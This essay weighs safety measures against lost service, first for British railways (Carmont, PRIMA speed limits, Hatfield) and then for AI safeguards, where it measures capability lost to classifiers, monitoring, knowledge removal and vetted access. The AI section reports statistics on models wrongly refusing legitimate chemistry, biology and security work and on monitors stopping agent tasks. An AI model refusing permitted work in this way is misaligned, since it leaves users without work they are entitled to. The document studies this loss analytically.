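The period a calculation covers can also affect the verdict. ORR assesses a measure over its whole life, even if the operator's contract ends sooner. If the benefits run for ten years, the costs should be counted for ten years too, even though a different company may bear the later ones. This is a small departure from the rule that only the duty holder's own costs count. If an operator with three years left counted only its own lost fares, they would come to £2.80 million and reduce the ratio to 1.05.

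### Why fares and passengers' time overlap

The £4.42 of cost for each £1 of benefit is probably too high, because some of the operator's lost revenue may be money that passengers have kept. Suppose £400,000 of the operator's £1 million loss is refunds and cheaper tickets offered because the trains are slower. Passengers have then recovered £400,000 of their £3 million loss. This reduces the combined loss from £4 million to £3.6 million a year, and the ratio from 4.42 to 4.05.

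Passengers who stop using the train create another overlap. They no longer sit through the delay, so an analyst who multiplies the extra minutes by the old number of passengers will count time that nobody lost. They still lose something, because they preferred the original train to the alternatives, but that loss may be smaller than the value of the delay they avoided.

Fares the railway loses may not be a loss to society. If a passenger spends the same £10 on a coach ticket, the coach company gains what the railway loses. The train operator can still count the £10 in its cost-benefit analysis, because the rule covers the duty holder's costs. The rule therefore leaves out some real losses to the public and includes some payments that only move from one company to another.

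### Should passengers' time count?

Passenger Focus, the passengers' watchdog, challenged the rule in 2008 because it thought it odd to include benefits to third parties but not costs to them. ORR replied that its approach was consistent with the legal test, which compares the net costs to duty holders with the safety benefits to society.

That reply describes the asymmetry more than it justifies it, but there are good reasons for the rule. The company creates the risk, and the duty exists to protect other people from it. If the company could count everyone's inconvenience, it could reject almost any measure that delayed trains on a busy line, even one that would save many lives. Its excuse would get stronger as the line got busier, although a busier line may also have more people to protect.

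Lost revenue, like a factory's lost output, is also easier to check than the cost of passengers' time, because it can be compared with sales. The cost of time depends heavily on the value the analyst gives to an hour, and a company that wanted to avoid a safety measure would have a reason to choose a high value. A standard government value would reduce this problem, but the total could still far exceed the safety benefit.

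On the other hand, the rule leaves out most of the loss from a slow railway. In the extended example, passengers bear three-quarters of the service loss before any adjustment for overlap. By contrast, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) says that when the government appraises transport schemes, the effects on users should include "all significant user costs and benefits". The government could therefore justify spending millions to save passengers five minutes, and a later safety measure could add the five minutes back without anyone counting the loss.

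Lost fares are also a poor measure of passengers' lost time. Fare revenue falls most when passengers have a good alternative. On a route that competes with airlines, a delay of a few minutes might cost the operator a lot of revenue. Commuters who have no other practical way to get to work will mostly keep buying tickets, so a much longer delay might cost the operator almost nothing. The narrow rule therefore makes it easiest to slow trains for the passengers who have the least choice.

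If the operator had to refund passengers for the full £3 million a year of lost time, the refunds would become its own cost, and the ratio would rise to 4.42 even under the narrow rule. A refund scheme meant to protect passengers would therefore strengthen the company's case against making them safer.

Counting passengers' time in the company's legal test would fix these problems but create a worse one, because the company could use other people's losses to avoid its duty. The narrow rule seems right for deciding what a company may refuse to do. But it is a poor guide to whether slower trains are good for the public, and the government has no reason to follow it when deciding what to fund or regulate.

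The government can use the wider calculation to justify paying for a better option. Suppose an extra £20 million of track work would achieve the same safety without slowing the trains. The operator would not fund this on financial grounds, since it would save only £8.32 million in lost revenue. But the service loss to the operator and passengers together is about £33 million, or £30 million after allowing for refunds and cheaper tickets, so the work would be worth public money. The operator would still have to run the slower trains until the work was finished.

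## Rail decisions that made trains slower or fewer

### Carmont and the 40 mph limits

On the morning of 12 August 2020, a landslip blocked the railway near Carmont, in north-east Scotland, and a signaller stopped a passenger train bound for Glasgow. The train waited about two and a half hours before it could turn back towards Stonehaven. The driver asked whether there was a speed restriction, and the signaller told him to run at normal speed, according to The Independent's *Train driver told to go at normal speed just minutes before derailment*. A few minutes later the train hit gravel that heavy rain had washed onto the track and derailed at about 73 mph, killing the driver, the conductor and a passenger.

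Returning at 40 mph instead of the line's normal 75 mph would have added only three and a half minutes over five miles, and the train was already hours late. It would also have hit the gravel with about 30% of the energy it had at 73 mph, though it isn't certain that everyone would have survived.

Nobody weighed those minutes against the risk. Network Rail's standards required a special team to meet in such weather, but the team did not meet. The signaller had followed the rulebook. Network Rail's route director for Scotland called it "the safety gospel" in evidence reported in The Independent's *Signaller ‘compliant’ with rules in instructions to train crash driver, FAI told*. Network Rail has since added a clause that lets staff depart from the rulebook, mainly where it has a gap or where following it would be less safe.

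After the accident, Network Rail made much more use of blanket speed restrictions, which slow every train over a wide area. RSSB's *Modelling Data for a Rainy Day* explains that trains had to slow to 40 mph once rainfall passed a threshold. The threshold was the same across the network, whether the line ran through a steep Victorian cutting or over flat ground. RSSB's *Improving speed limits for a safe and efficient service in bad weather* says that Network Rail meant these limits as an emergency measure and lacked detailed data on their wider effects.

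The delay caused by speed limits is hard to isolate. Network Rail's *Preparing our railway for heavy rain* (2024) puts weather-related delays in 2023 at about 900,000 minutes, but that total also includes delays from floods, landslips and other disruption.

The courts gave Network Rail a strong reason to be cautious. It admitted health and safety failings and was fined £6.7 million in 2023. Its safety and engineering director, Martin Frobisher, said the prosecution had treated the train's speed as the direct cause of the accident. "The question is whether we have become too risk averse. I think we have," he told Clifton in *Better forecasting of where the danger lies*.

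A later inquiry put more emphasis on the drain. In November 2026 a sheriff found that the derailment could have been avoided if the contractor, Carillion, had built the drain correctly (Bestwick, 2026, *Derailment could have been avoided if drain built correctly, sheriff finds*). She also found that Network Rail had failed to make sure the drain matched its design (Forbes, *Fatal train derailment could have been avoided, inquiry finds*).

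The two findings are compatible. A sound drain removes the hazard, and a speed limit is an interim control where the drains and slopes are not yet sound. Network Rail is building, rebuilding or improving the maintenance of more than 600,000 metres of drains, but that will take years, and until then it has to decide how much to slow the trains.

### What PRIMA calculates

RSSB developed a planning tool called PRIMA to help with that decision. The name stands for "proportionate risk response when implementing mitigating speeds to assets". For each section of a route, PRIMA compares the danger of running trains at a given speed in heavy rain with the dangers and costs of slowing them down.

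According to Computer Weekly's *Network Rail on the data-driven decisions keeping our railways safe* (2024), Britain's railways have more than 250,000 earthworks, meaning cuttings and embankments, and RSSB had data on about 100 characteristics of each. It combined this data with Met Office rainfall records for each square kilometre at five-minute intervals. One model estimates the chance that an earthwork will fail in a given amount of rain, and another the chance that the failure will put something dangerous on the track.

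Campion and Ganthy (2023), in *Operational Response to Extreme Weather Events*, describe the remaining steps in an early version of the tool:

1. PRIMA estimates the chance that a train will derail and the likely casualties, given its speed and how many trains use the line. It counts injuries as fractions of a death.
2. It works out how many minutes of delay a speed limit would cause, including delays that spread to other trains.
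3. It converts those minutes into expected deaths and injuries elsewhere on the railway.
4. It adds the two risks together for each possible response, from normal running to a complete suspension of service.

The third step is the unusual one. Late trains crowd platforms, where people fall, and frustrate passengers, some of whom assault staff. Late trains also meet more red signals, which gives drivers more chances to pass one by mistake. RSSB had already found a correlation between delays and these accidents when it studied train radio failures. RSSB's *Safety data and performance* says the same approach showed that stopping a train immediately may not be the best response to a failed radio.

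PRIMA also estimates the economic cost of delay. Frobisher gave Clifton the rule for comparing this cost with safety:

acceptable cost of delay = risk removed × VPF × disproportion factor

He used a value of preventing a fatality (VPF) of £2.3 million and rearranged the usual test for gross disproportion to find the largest delay the railway should accept.

The following invented example shows how it works for one storm on one section of line. Risks are in expected deaths per 10,000 such storms.

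| Speed | Derailment risk | Risk caused by delay | Total risk | Cost of delay per storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 0 | 30 | £0 |
| 80 mph | 10 | 1 | 11 | £4,000 |
| 50 mph | 4 | 4 | 8 | £14,000 |
| 20 mph | 2 | 12 | 14 | £40,000 |

Slowing trains from normal speed to 80 mph prevents 19 deaths per 10,000 storms, which is worth £4,370 per storm. With a disproportion factor of 3, Network Rail should accept a delay costing up to £13,110, so it has to impose the 80 mph limit.

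Slowing trains further to 50 mph prevents only three more deaths per 10,000 storms. Network Rail should pay at most £2,070 per storm for that, and the extra delay costs £10,000, so it can refuse to impose the lower limit. Slowing trains to 20 mph makes the railway more dangerous than at 50 mph, so it would be wrong even if it cost nothing.

Comparing each speed with the next one can change the decision. If Network Rail compared 50 mph only with normal running, it would find that the limit removes 22 deaths per 10,000 storms at a cost of £14,000, which would be acceptable at a factor of 3. It would then impose a 50 mph limit without noticing that 80 mph provides most of the safety for less than a third of the cost.

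### How far to trust the result

The estimates of derailment risk depend on rare events. Mike Briggs, RSSB's director of data insights, told Computer Weekly that few earthwork failures had occurred in the period his team studied, so it had to check that the models were statistically significant. Even a statistically significant model can be badly wrong about a particular slope.

The conversion of delay into injuries is less certain. It relies on a correlation, and crowded stations may have both more delays and more falls without one causing the other. Storms may also differ from radio failures, because storms are forecast and some passengers will have stayed at home. If the conversion overstates the harm from delay, PRIMA will be biased towards speeds that are too high.

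It is also unclear whose losses PRIMA includes. Frobisher described the economic figure as a proxy for the effect on passengers, but under ORR's 2016 guidance a company could count only its own losses. RSSB's *Proportionate Risk Response to Implementing Mitigating Speeds to Assets* mentions lost revenue and financial penalties, which fall on rail companies. If the figure also included passengers' uncompensated time, PRIMA might justify faster trains than the law allows.

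Network Rail does not rely on the tool alone. Frobisher pointed out that a local engineer can tell when a river has burst its banks and is soaking the foot of an embankment, which the model can't detect. Staff also have to turn the results into instructions a driver can follow. PRIMA divided the line between Preston and Carlisle into 20 segments, each with its own recommended speed, at a time when drivers learned about restrictions from a notice in the depot at the start of a shift.

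### What PRIMA changed

That line is the clearest example of a change in speed. In early 2024, Frobisher said that trains would run at 50 mph in a very heavy storm, whereas the speed recommended under PRIMA was about 80 mph in the same conditions.

The route is about 90 miles long, so a train would take 108 minutes at a constant 50 mph and about 68 minutes at 80 mph. The faster train would save passengers about 40 minutes, but it would have more than two and a half times the energy if it hit a landslip.

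RSSB and Network Rail first tried the PRIMA tool in March 2023 as a desktop exercise, without using the results to run trains. They have since trialled it on two routes in north-west England and four in Scotland. Network Rail says that PRIMA has allowed it to raise speeds safely in some cases. Both organisations describe the results as positive, but neither says how many minutes were saved. RSSB's earlier *How the whole system risk model stops rail overcompensating for extreme weather* gives some support to this approach. It concludes that blanket limits across the whole network are probably too cautious, because their effects depend so much on local conditions.

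A tool called GUSTO uses data on terrain, vegetation and past incidents to decide where trains should slow down. Beard (2025) says that it avoided an estimated 10,000 minutes of delay during Storm Isha in January 2024 by keeping low-risk routes open. That is about 1% of a year's weather delays. But the estimate leaves out how much extra risk the faster trains ran.

ORR supports targeted limits in principle. Its economics director, Will Godfrey, told Clifton that they work only when people trust the data and know how to use it. His colleague Steve Fletcher agreed that blanket limits are "not ideal" but did not accept that Network Rail had become too risk averse.

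In October 2025 ORR's safety directorate advertised for an independent risk analysis of the tool. ORR's *PRIMA Risk Analysis* (2025) estimates that the contract will be worth £10,000 before tax and last three months, which is probably enough money and time to check the method but not to rebuild the model.

On 3 November 2025, a passenger train hit a landslip near Shap, on the line between Preston and Carlisle. It was travelling at about 83 mph in heavy, sustained rain. RAIB, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reports that four of the 95 people on board needed treatment for minor injuries.

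The derailment at Shap doesn't prove that PRIMA's speeds are too high. Its relevance depends on whether staff used the tool that morning and what it recommended. The early version that Campion and Ganthy describe covered short, intense storms, not long periods of rain. Any limit above zero also leaves some risk, so a fair test would compare the number of derailments over many storms with the number that PRIMA predicted.

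### Protecting track workers

In July 2019 a train killed two track workers at Margam in south Wales. Five days later, ORR served two improvement notices, formal orders requiring Network Rail to fix its protection of track workers. More than 60 near misses had occurred before the accident, despite a programme to reduce them.

Much of the danger to track workers came from working on lines that were still open, with a lookout to warn of approaching trains. To reduce this danger, Network Rail cut back this kind of work and more often closed the line while people were on it. Arup reports that the work then takes longer to arrange and is less efficient, and that the closures can disrupt trains or restrict when maintenance can happen.

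Network Rail did not weigh the safety benefit against the lost service before it committed to its plan. Arup found no cost-benefit analysis and no calculation of the safety benefit, and Arup itself does not estimate the lost service. Network Rail worked out the costs in 2020, after it had agreed the plan with the Office of Rail and Road, and they did not affect the decision to go ahead.

Network Rail acted this way because it believed it had to deliver everything it had agreed would satisfy the notices. ORR told Arup that the reasonable practicability test still applied to the agreed actions. If ORR is right, Network Rail could have compared line closures with other protection that met the same aim, such as automatic warning systems or drones that inspect the track without anyone walking on it. It introduced some of this technology, but a later review called the rollout the weakest part of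 the programme.

Arup also records that the safety benefits alone would not have justified the programme, but this is hard to accept as a finding because nobody had calculated them. Network Rail reported £262 million of costs associated with track-worker safety between 2019 and 2024, though some of that may be due to wider maintenance changes. At a VPF of £2.3 million and a disproportion factor of 3, the law would require spending on that scale only if it prevented the equivalent of at least 38 deaths. That may be too many to expect, but knowing would have required an estimate of the risk, and Arup says Network Rail had no clear view of one.

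Including the lost train service would have raised the required number further. Network Rail could have estimated the loss from the number of extra closures, the trains that normally ran at those times, and the compensation it would owe. The timing matters because a closure at three in the morning might affect no passenger trains.

Some safety programmes do not reduce access. Arup's case study of electrical safety describes a programme to make it safer and quicker to switch off the power supply before people work near it. The new method saves 30 minutes each time, so workers can do more during each closure.

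### Fog at Tibberton

Arup's other case about trains and people on the track began when a train hit and killed a pedestrian in fog at a footpath crossing in Tibberton, Worcestershire. The crossing had no lights or barriers, so walkers had to look for trains. RAIB recommended that Network Rail assess the danger of fog at similar crossings and find ways to reduce it.

Network Rail responded with a tool that estimates how often fog affects each crossing, and with guidance for the managers who assess the crossings. Possible measures include signs telling train drivers to sound the horn in fog and small red and green lights for walkers. Arup does not list slower trains among the measures, and it mentions no estimate of lost service.

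Slowing trains in fog would be a poor option. Suppose a walker needs 10 seconds to cross and can see 100 metres. A train at 90 mph covers that distance in about 2.5 seconds. To give the walker 10 seconds, every train would have to slow to roughly 22 mph at every affected crossing whenever there was fog. Warning lights work however thick the fog is and let trains keep their speed.

In three sample assessments after the accident, Network Rail judged lights reasonably practicable at every crossing. It also recommended closing one of them, Bosley's Footpath. Closing a crossing leaves train passengers no worse off, but walkers lose their route, and some may take a more dangerous road instead.

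### What the regulator found

ORR's wider review of the industry in March 2025, which Godfrey and Hines followed up a year later, found good evidence that most companies test whether safety measures are reasonably practicable before acting, but that they do so inconsistently. It also found that operators gave limited attention to the cost of safety measures in their yearly business plans. Arup was told that Network Rail rarely used numbers to test reasonable practicability, except at level crossings.

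ORR recommended that Network Rail reconsider major safety measures when their costs or benefits change significantly. Such a review would have helped with track-worker safety, where the full cost became clear only after the decision.

By March 2026, according to Godfrey and Hines, Network Rail had introduced guidance requiring it to keep reviewing the costs and benefits of its programmes. It also had to show that it had considered reasonable practicability before major investments. ORR was training its own staff in cost-benefit analysis and looking at how inspectors might use it where no established standard exists.

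These changes should make lost service easier to notice, but they don't guarantee that anyone will estimate it. Network Rail's new CBA tool has a section for operating costs and savings, where a planner could enter the cost of delay. Network Rail had applied the tool to three accident recommendations, but none of them proposed slower trains, so they were a weak test of whether planners would do this. PRIMA is a better test, and RSSB's Ben Gilmartin presents it as an example of the industry's guidance in use (Gilmartin, in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*).

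### When passengers move to the roads

PRIMA's knock-on risks, as RSSB describes them, arise on the railway. Frobisher also made a broader argument: if trains always stopped in severe weather, people would still travel, but by a less safe form of transport. He didn't put a number on this risk displacement. The calculation itself is simple:

net deaths prevented = deaths prevented on the railway − deaths caused elsewhere

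Suppose a permanent speed limit prevents 2 deaths a year on the railway but leads some passengers to drive instead, which adds 0.5 road deaths a year. The limit then prevents 1.5 deaths a year overall, worth £3.45 million a year at £2.3 million per death prevented.

The 0.5 has now done its work, and must not appear again as a cost. If the limit also costs the operator £10 million a year in lost revenue, the treatment of the road deaths changes the result as follows:

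| Treatment of the 0.5 road deaths | Cost | Safety benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | £10 million | £4.6 million | 2.2 |
| Subtracted from the benefit | £10 million | £3.45 million | 2.9 |
| Subtracted, and also added as a cost of £1.15 million | £11.15 million | £3.45 million | 3.2 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator has to keep the limit unless it makes the mistake in the last row.

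The first row may be right for the operator, whose legal duty may not extend to road accidents. The government should use the second because it is responsible for roads as well as railways. Either way, the limit would lead to more deaths overall only if it caused more than two road deaths a year.

Anyone who claims displacement needs evidence for each step of the argument. They have to show how many fewer passengers travelled by rail than would have without the measure. They also need to know what the passengers who left did instead, since someone who stays at home or takes a coach adds much less risk than someone who drives. Finally, they need the length of the replacement journeys and the death rate for the roads and weather in question, because motorways are safer than country roads and driving in a storm is more dangerous than driving on a dry day.

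If driving causes 2 more deaths per billion passenger miles than rail (an invented rate), 250 million passenger miles a year would have to move from rail to road to cause 0.5 extra deaths a year. That is 2.5 million journeys of 100 miles. A speed limit that adds a few minutes to a commuter line is unlikely to shift that much travel.

But passengers switching from rail to road can still matter when the safety gain is small. In the earlier storm example, lowering the limit from 80 to 50 mph prevented three deaths per 10,000 storms. If the lower limit made 1,000 people drive 100 miles each in each storm, the extra road risk would be two deaths per 10,000 storms, offsetting two-thirds of the gain.

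### Hatfield

The speed restrictions after the Hatfield derailment are the best-known British case of a safety measure that had a serious chance of shifting passengers from rail to road. On 17 October 2000, a rail full of fine cracks broke under a London to Leeds express, and four passengers died. Railtrack, which owned the track before Network Rail, did not know how many other rails were in the same condition, so it imposed emergency speed limits at more than a thousand places. The disruption lasted for months.

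As with the limits after Carmont, trains slowed in many places because Railtrack didn't know which places were dangerous. Better records of the rails would have let it protect passengers with far fewer restrictions. By the time it discovered the problem, it could get that information only by inspecting the track, and it had good reason to be careful until it had done so.

Many passengers stopped taking the train, and some of them must have driven instead. Any extra road deaths should be compared with the deaths that later derailments would have caused if trains had kept running at full speed over cracked rails, a number that is very uncertain. The four deaths at Hatfield do not belong in this comparison, because the restrictions came after the crash and could not have prevented them.

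The effect on road travel is also hard to estimate. That autumn was exceptionally wet, and floods closed both railway lines and roads, so attributing the whole fall in rail travel to the speed restrictions would exaggerate their effect. A sound estimate would compare lines with many restrictions to similar lines with few, and use surveys to find out how people who stopped taking the train travelled instead.

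### The dispute over European train control

Hatfield's restrictions were temporary, but a proposal made soon afterwards might have reduced the number of trains for much longer. After fatal collisions at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, a joint public inquiry recommended fitting the European Train Control System to the faster main lines by fixed dates. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver is going too fast or is about to pass a red signal.

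In 2002 the industry objected that fitting the system so early would reduce capacity and push travellers onto the roads. The simplest version sends information to a train only at fixed points along the track. If a signal changes to green just after a train passes one of these points, the train may have to keep slowing until it reaches the next. On a busy line, this means fewer trains an hour.

The argument is plausible, but only for lines and times of day when trains are already full. Where there are spare seats, passengers from a cancelled train can take another one. The railway was already installing the simpler train protection required by the 1999 regulations, so the European system's safety benefit should include only accidents that the simpler equipment would not have prevented. Displacement matters more when compared with this smaller benefit.

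The industry preferred to wait for a version that would not reduce capacity. Suppose that fitting the early version prevents 2 deaths a year on the railway and adds 0.5 on the roads, as in the speed limit example. Over 30 years it prevents a net 45 deaths. If the better version arrives after six years and adds no road deaths, it prevents 2 a year for the remaining 24 years, or 48. Waiting is then slightly better, unless the railway can fit the early version first and upgrade it later.

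The result depends on the better version arriving on time. If the wait grows to ten years, the total falls to 40, and the railway should have fitted the early version. The government did not enforce the inquiry's dates, and more than twenty years later most of Britain's main-line network still runs without the European system.

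## What safeguards take away from AI systems, and how the loss is measured

A railway can count lost service in minutes of delay and cancelled trains, but AI systems have no single unit for what they lose, because one system may draft letters, check contracts and look for security flaws in software. A safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, can ruin the system's performance at one of these jobs and leave the others unaffected. AI capability is what a system can do for its users, including how reliably and how fast. Anyone weighing a loss of AI capability against safety must first measure that loss.

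### How each safeguard removes function

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data to predict what comes next, then trains it to follow instructions and solve problems. People use the model through a chat window, or as an agent that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser. Businesses can also connect their own software to it through a programming interface (API).

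Many of a model's abilities can do both good and harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of biological knowledge that helps a model support vaccine development but could also help someone modify a pathogen. Safeguards against the harmful use therefore tend to remove some of the good one. The main types do this in different ways:

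| Safeguard | How it removes function | Unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | Share of legitimate requests refused |
| Classifiers | A separate model checks requests and answers, then blocks some or passes them to a weaker model | Share of legitimate requests blocked; lower quality; added computing cost |
| Vetted access | Only approved users get certain functions | Legitimate users excluded, and for how long |
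| Monitoring | Software watches what the model is doing and can pause or stop a task | Added computing cost; delay; legitimate tasks stopped |
| Knowledge removal | The developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, or trains the finished model to lose it | Change in score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks |
| Pausing or withholding | The developer interrupts training or doesn't release a model | Months of delay |

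### Counting wrongful refusals

The most common measure is the false-refusal rate:

false-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests

If a system receives 2,000 legitimate requests and refuses 10 of them, the rate is 0.5%. Harmful requests aren't counted in either number, so refusing more of them doesn't change the rate.

Legitimate requests are hard to identify because a chemistry student and a poisoner can type the same question. Developers can test a system on questions that reviewers have judged harmless, or compare all refusals on real traffic before and after adding a safeguard.

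Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two classifiers designed to block information about chemical weapons, one checking the user's request and the other checking the model's answer as it appears. In automated tests, the protected system refused over 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic to Claude's website, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

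Some of those extra refusals were presumably correct, so 0.38 points is not a false-refusal rate. But if nearly all the traffic was legitimate, the classifiers can't have raised the false-refusal rate by much more than 0.38 points.

The results were much worse for advanced chemistry. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap shows that an average can be a very poor description of a specialist's experience, although a working chemist's requests differ from exam questions and wouldn't necessarily be refused one time in four.

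Suppose a system gets 100,000 legitimate requests a day, 1,000 of them from chemists, and refuses 26% of the chemists' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's.

| Users | Legitimate requests | Refused | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| All users | 100,000 | 359 | 0.36% |

Chemists make 1% of the requests but receive 72% of the wrongful refusals. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and think the safeguard did almost no harm. To see it, the developer has to measure the rate of wrongful refusals separately for each profession, or at least for each subject.

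A test in biology found large differences between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper that proposes a system for screening genetic designs, reports how three Claude models handled biological sequences that they had to classify as safe or hazardous. Sometimes a model declined to engage with the sequence at all:

| Model | Declined harmless sequences (95% confidence interval) | Declined toxins (95% confidence interval) |
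|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% (4.2 to 9.4) | 76.4% (63.7 to 84.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% (32.7 to 42.6) | 82.8% (73.8 to 88.3) |

A biologist working with harmless sequences would lose more than a third of the work with Sonnet 5 and about a fifteenth with Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 declined slightly more toxins, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the two models may not differ there. Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but it also accepted every toxin as safe. A false-refusal rate is therefore of little use without a measure of how well the safeguard works on harmful requests.

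In this test, the user lost something even when the system refused to assess a toxin, because screening for toxins is a legitimate job that requires a verdict.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmless questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 90% if the tester leaves out the refusals, but 54% if each refusal counts as a failure. In the *BioFirewall* test, the share of toxins detected differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers excluded refusals or treated them as warnings. Anyone comparing scores with and without a safeguard needs to know which method the tester used.

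### Weaker answers, extra computing and lost knowledge

A classifier that passes suspicious requests to a weaker model may never refuse anything, so its false-refusal rate can be zero, but users whose requests are diverted lose the difference in quality between the two models. Suppose the stronger model succeeds at 70% of legitimate tasks, the weaker one succeeds at 50%, and the classifier diverts a tenth of them. The overall success rate falls only from 70% to 68%. But a user whose tasks always look suspicious gets 50%, and may not realise why the system is performing badly unless the developer discloses the switch.

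Running the classifiers costs money too. Sharma and colleagues found that each use of the protected system took 23.7% more computing. If a company spent £100 million a year on running a model, the classifiers would add £23.7 million. If it had no spare chips, it could serve about 19% fewer requests, since 1 / 1.237 is 0.81. The researchers reduced the delay by checking the answer while the model was still writing it, so users didn't have to wait for the whole text.

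These figures date from January 2025 and describe one design. The same team's earlier prototype, built mainly for robustness, refused substantially more requests. Better engineering therefore removed much of the loss within a single project, and the loss from today's classifiers may be quite different.

OpenAI has been less exact about how much compute its monitoring uses. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model it released that September, OpenAI says it monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". It doesn't give a percentage, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the amount with Anthropic's 23.7%.

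Monitoring can also stop legitimate work, and long tasks are more exposed to this than short ones. Suppose a monitor checks an agent's actions and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping the task at each check. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in n checks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A task with 10 checks has a 1% chance of being wrongly stopped, but a task with 200 checks has an 18% chance. A false-refusal rate per request would hide most of this loss, because users of agents care whether the whole task gets finished.

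The effect of removing knowledge needs a different measure, because a model that has never learned something gives a poor answer instead of refusing. A tester can compare the benchmark scores of models trained with and without the hazardous material, and should include neighbouring subjects as well as the hazardous one. An average across subjects can hide the loss. If filtering lowers a model's score in virology by 15 points and leaves 49 other subjects unchanged, the average over all 50 falls by only 0.3 points.

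The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use content would "severely degrade model usefulness" in legitimate science, medicine and security, but gives no measurements. It considers removing knowledge after training exploratory, and says developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment.

Removing knowledge from a model affects everyone who uses it, which is one reason for caution. A developer can turn off a classifier for a hospital laboratory, but it can't let the laboratory use knowledge the model doesn't have. It could build a separate model for each field, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this would raise development and maintenance costs.

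### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the rating for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, explained how the company would restrict these abilities.

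At launch, users could ask Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a flaw. Attackers need exploits, but defenders also write them to prove that a flaw is dangerous and to check that a repair works.

Some defenders get more access than others through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported in August that it had two tiers, with the more advanced model reserved for the higher one. Daybreak Blue is the tier for defenders, while Daybreak Red is for customers who test security by attacking systems with permission. OpenAI's plan for Astra in September divided users as follows:

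| User | Access to Astra's cyber functions |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Advanced work from the start |
| Daybreak Blue members | Advanced work later, as OpenAI expands access |
| Ordinary users | Basic defensive work, such as secure code review |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refusals of a broader range of requests |

Daybreak Blue members lose time because they have to wait, and ordinary users lose the function itself. A single false-refusal rate for Astra would mix all four groups, and it could leave out a security researcher whose legitimate work makes the account look risky.

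OpenAI's published scores don't measure the gap between these groups. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI notes that the Astra results in its announcement reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. An ordinary customer asking for the same exploits would presumably get mostly refusals, so the loss on this benchmark could be close to the full 100 points. To measure it, OpenAI would have to publish the default product's score as well.

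OpenAI did publish evidence of the benefit. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could achieve the same improvement by refusing more security requests of every kind, so readers also need the false-refusal rate for legitimate security work, which the announcement didn't include.

OpenAI's system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests, but the tests covered the model without the safeguards around it. With those safeguards, a classifier can still block a harmless request that the model would have answered. The tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't give a rate for everyday use. In the announcement, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards at launch to create "more friction than we ultimately intend".

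OpenAI warned that its checks might also slow, pause or stop legitimate work unrelated to security, including long-running agent tasks. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API stops. A false alarm that delays a ChatGPT user by a minute could therefore make an API customer lose a night's work.

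### Wider access since October

OpenAI has since moved some of the restricted work into a separate model. Its announcement of 5 November 2026, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduces a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* says that only a limited number of higher-tier customers received it at first. OpenAI says that Daybreak as a whole includes "thousands" of security professionals.

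It is hard to tell from that number how many people the restrictions exclude, because we don't know how many legitimate defenders would use the advanced functions if they could. If 50,000 had a good use for them and 5,000 had access, 90% would be excluded.

The membership also isn't a random sample of defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, supports a head start for defenders but thinks that vetting by identity leaves out independent maintainers of open-source software. He points out that the open-source projects large companies depend on don't have corporate security budgets.

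OpenAI has partly addressed this by searching for flaws itself. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI found and reported at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, and one of its researchers said it was using a significant amount of computing on open-source software without charge. This protects the projects OpenAI chooses, but maintainers of other projects still can't run the search themselves.

The restrictions will probably keep changing with each model. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to misuse got worse. So a false-refusal rate measured on the September model may be wrong for the November models.

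### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

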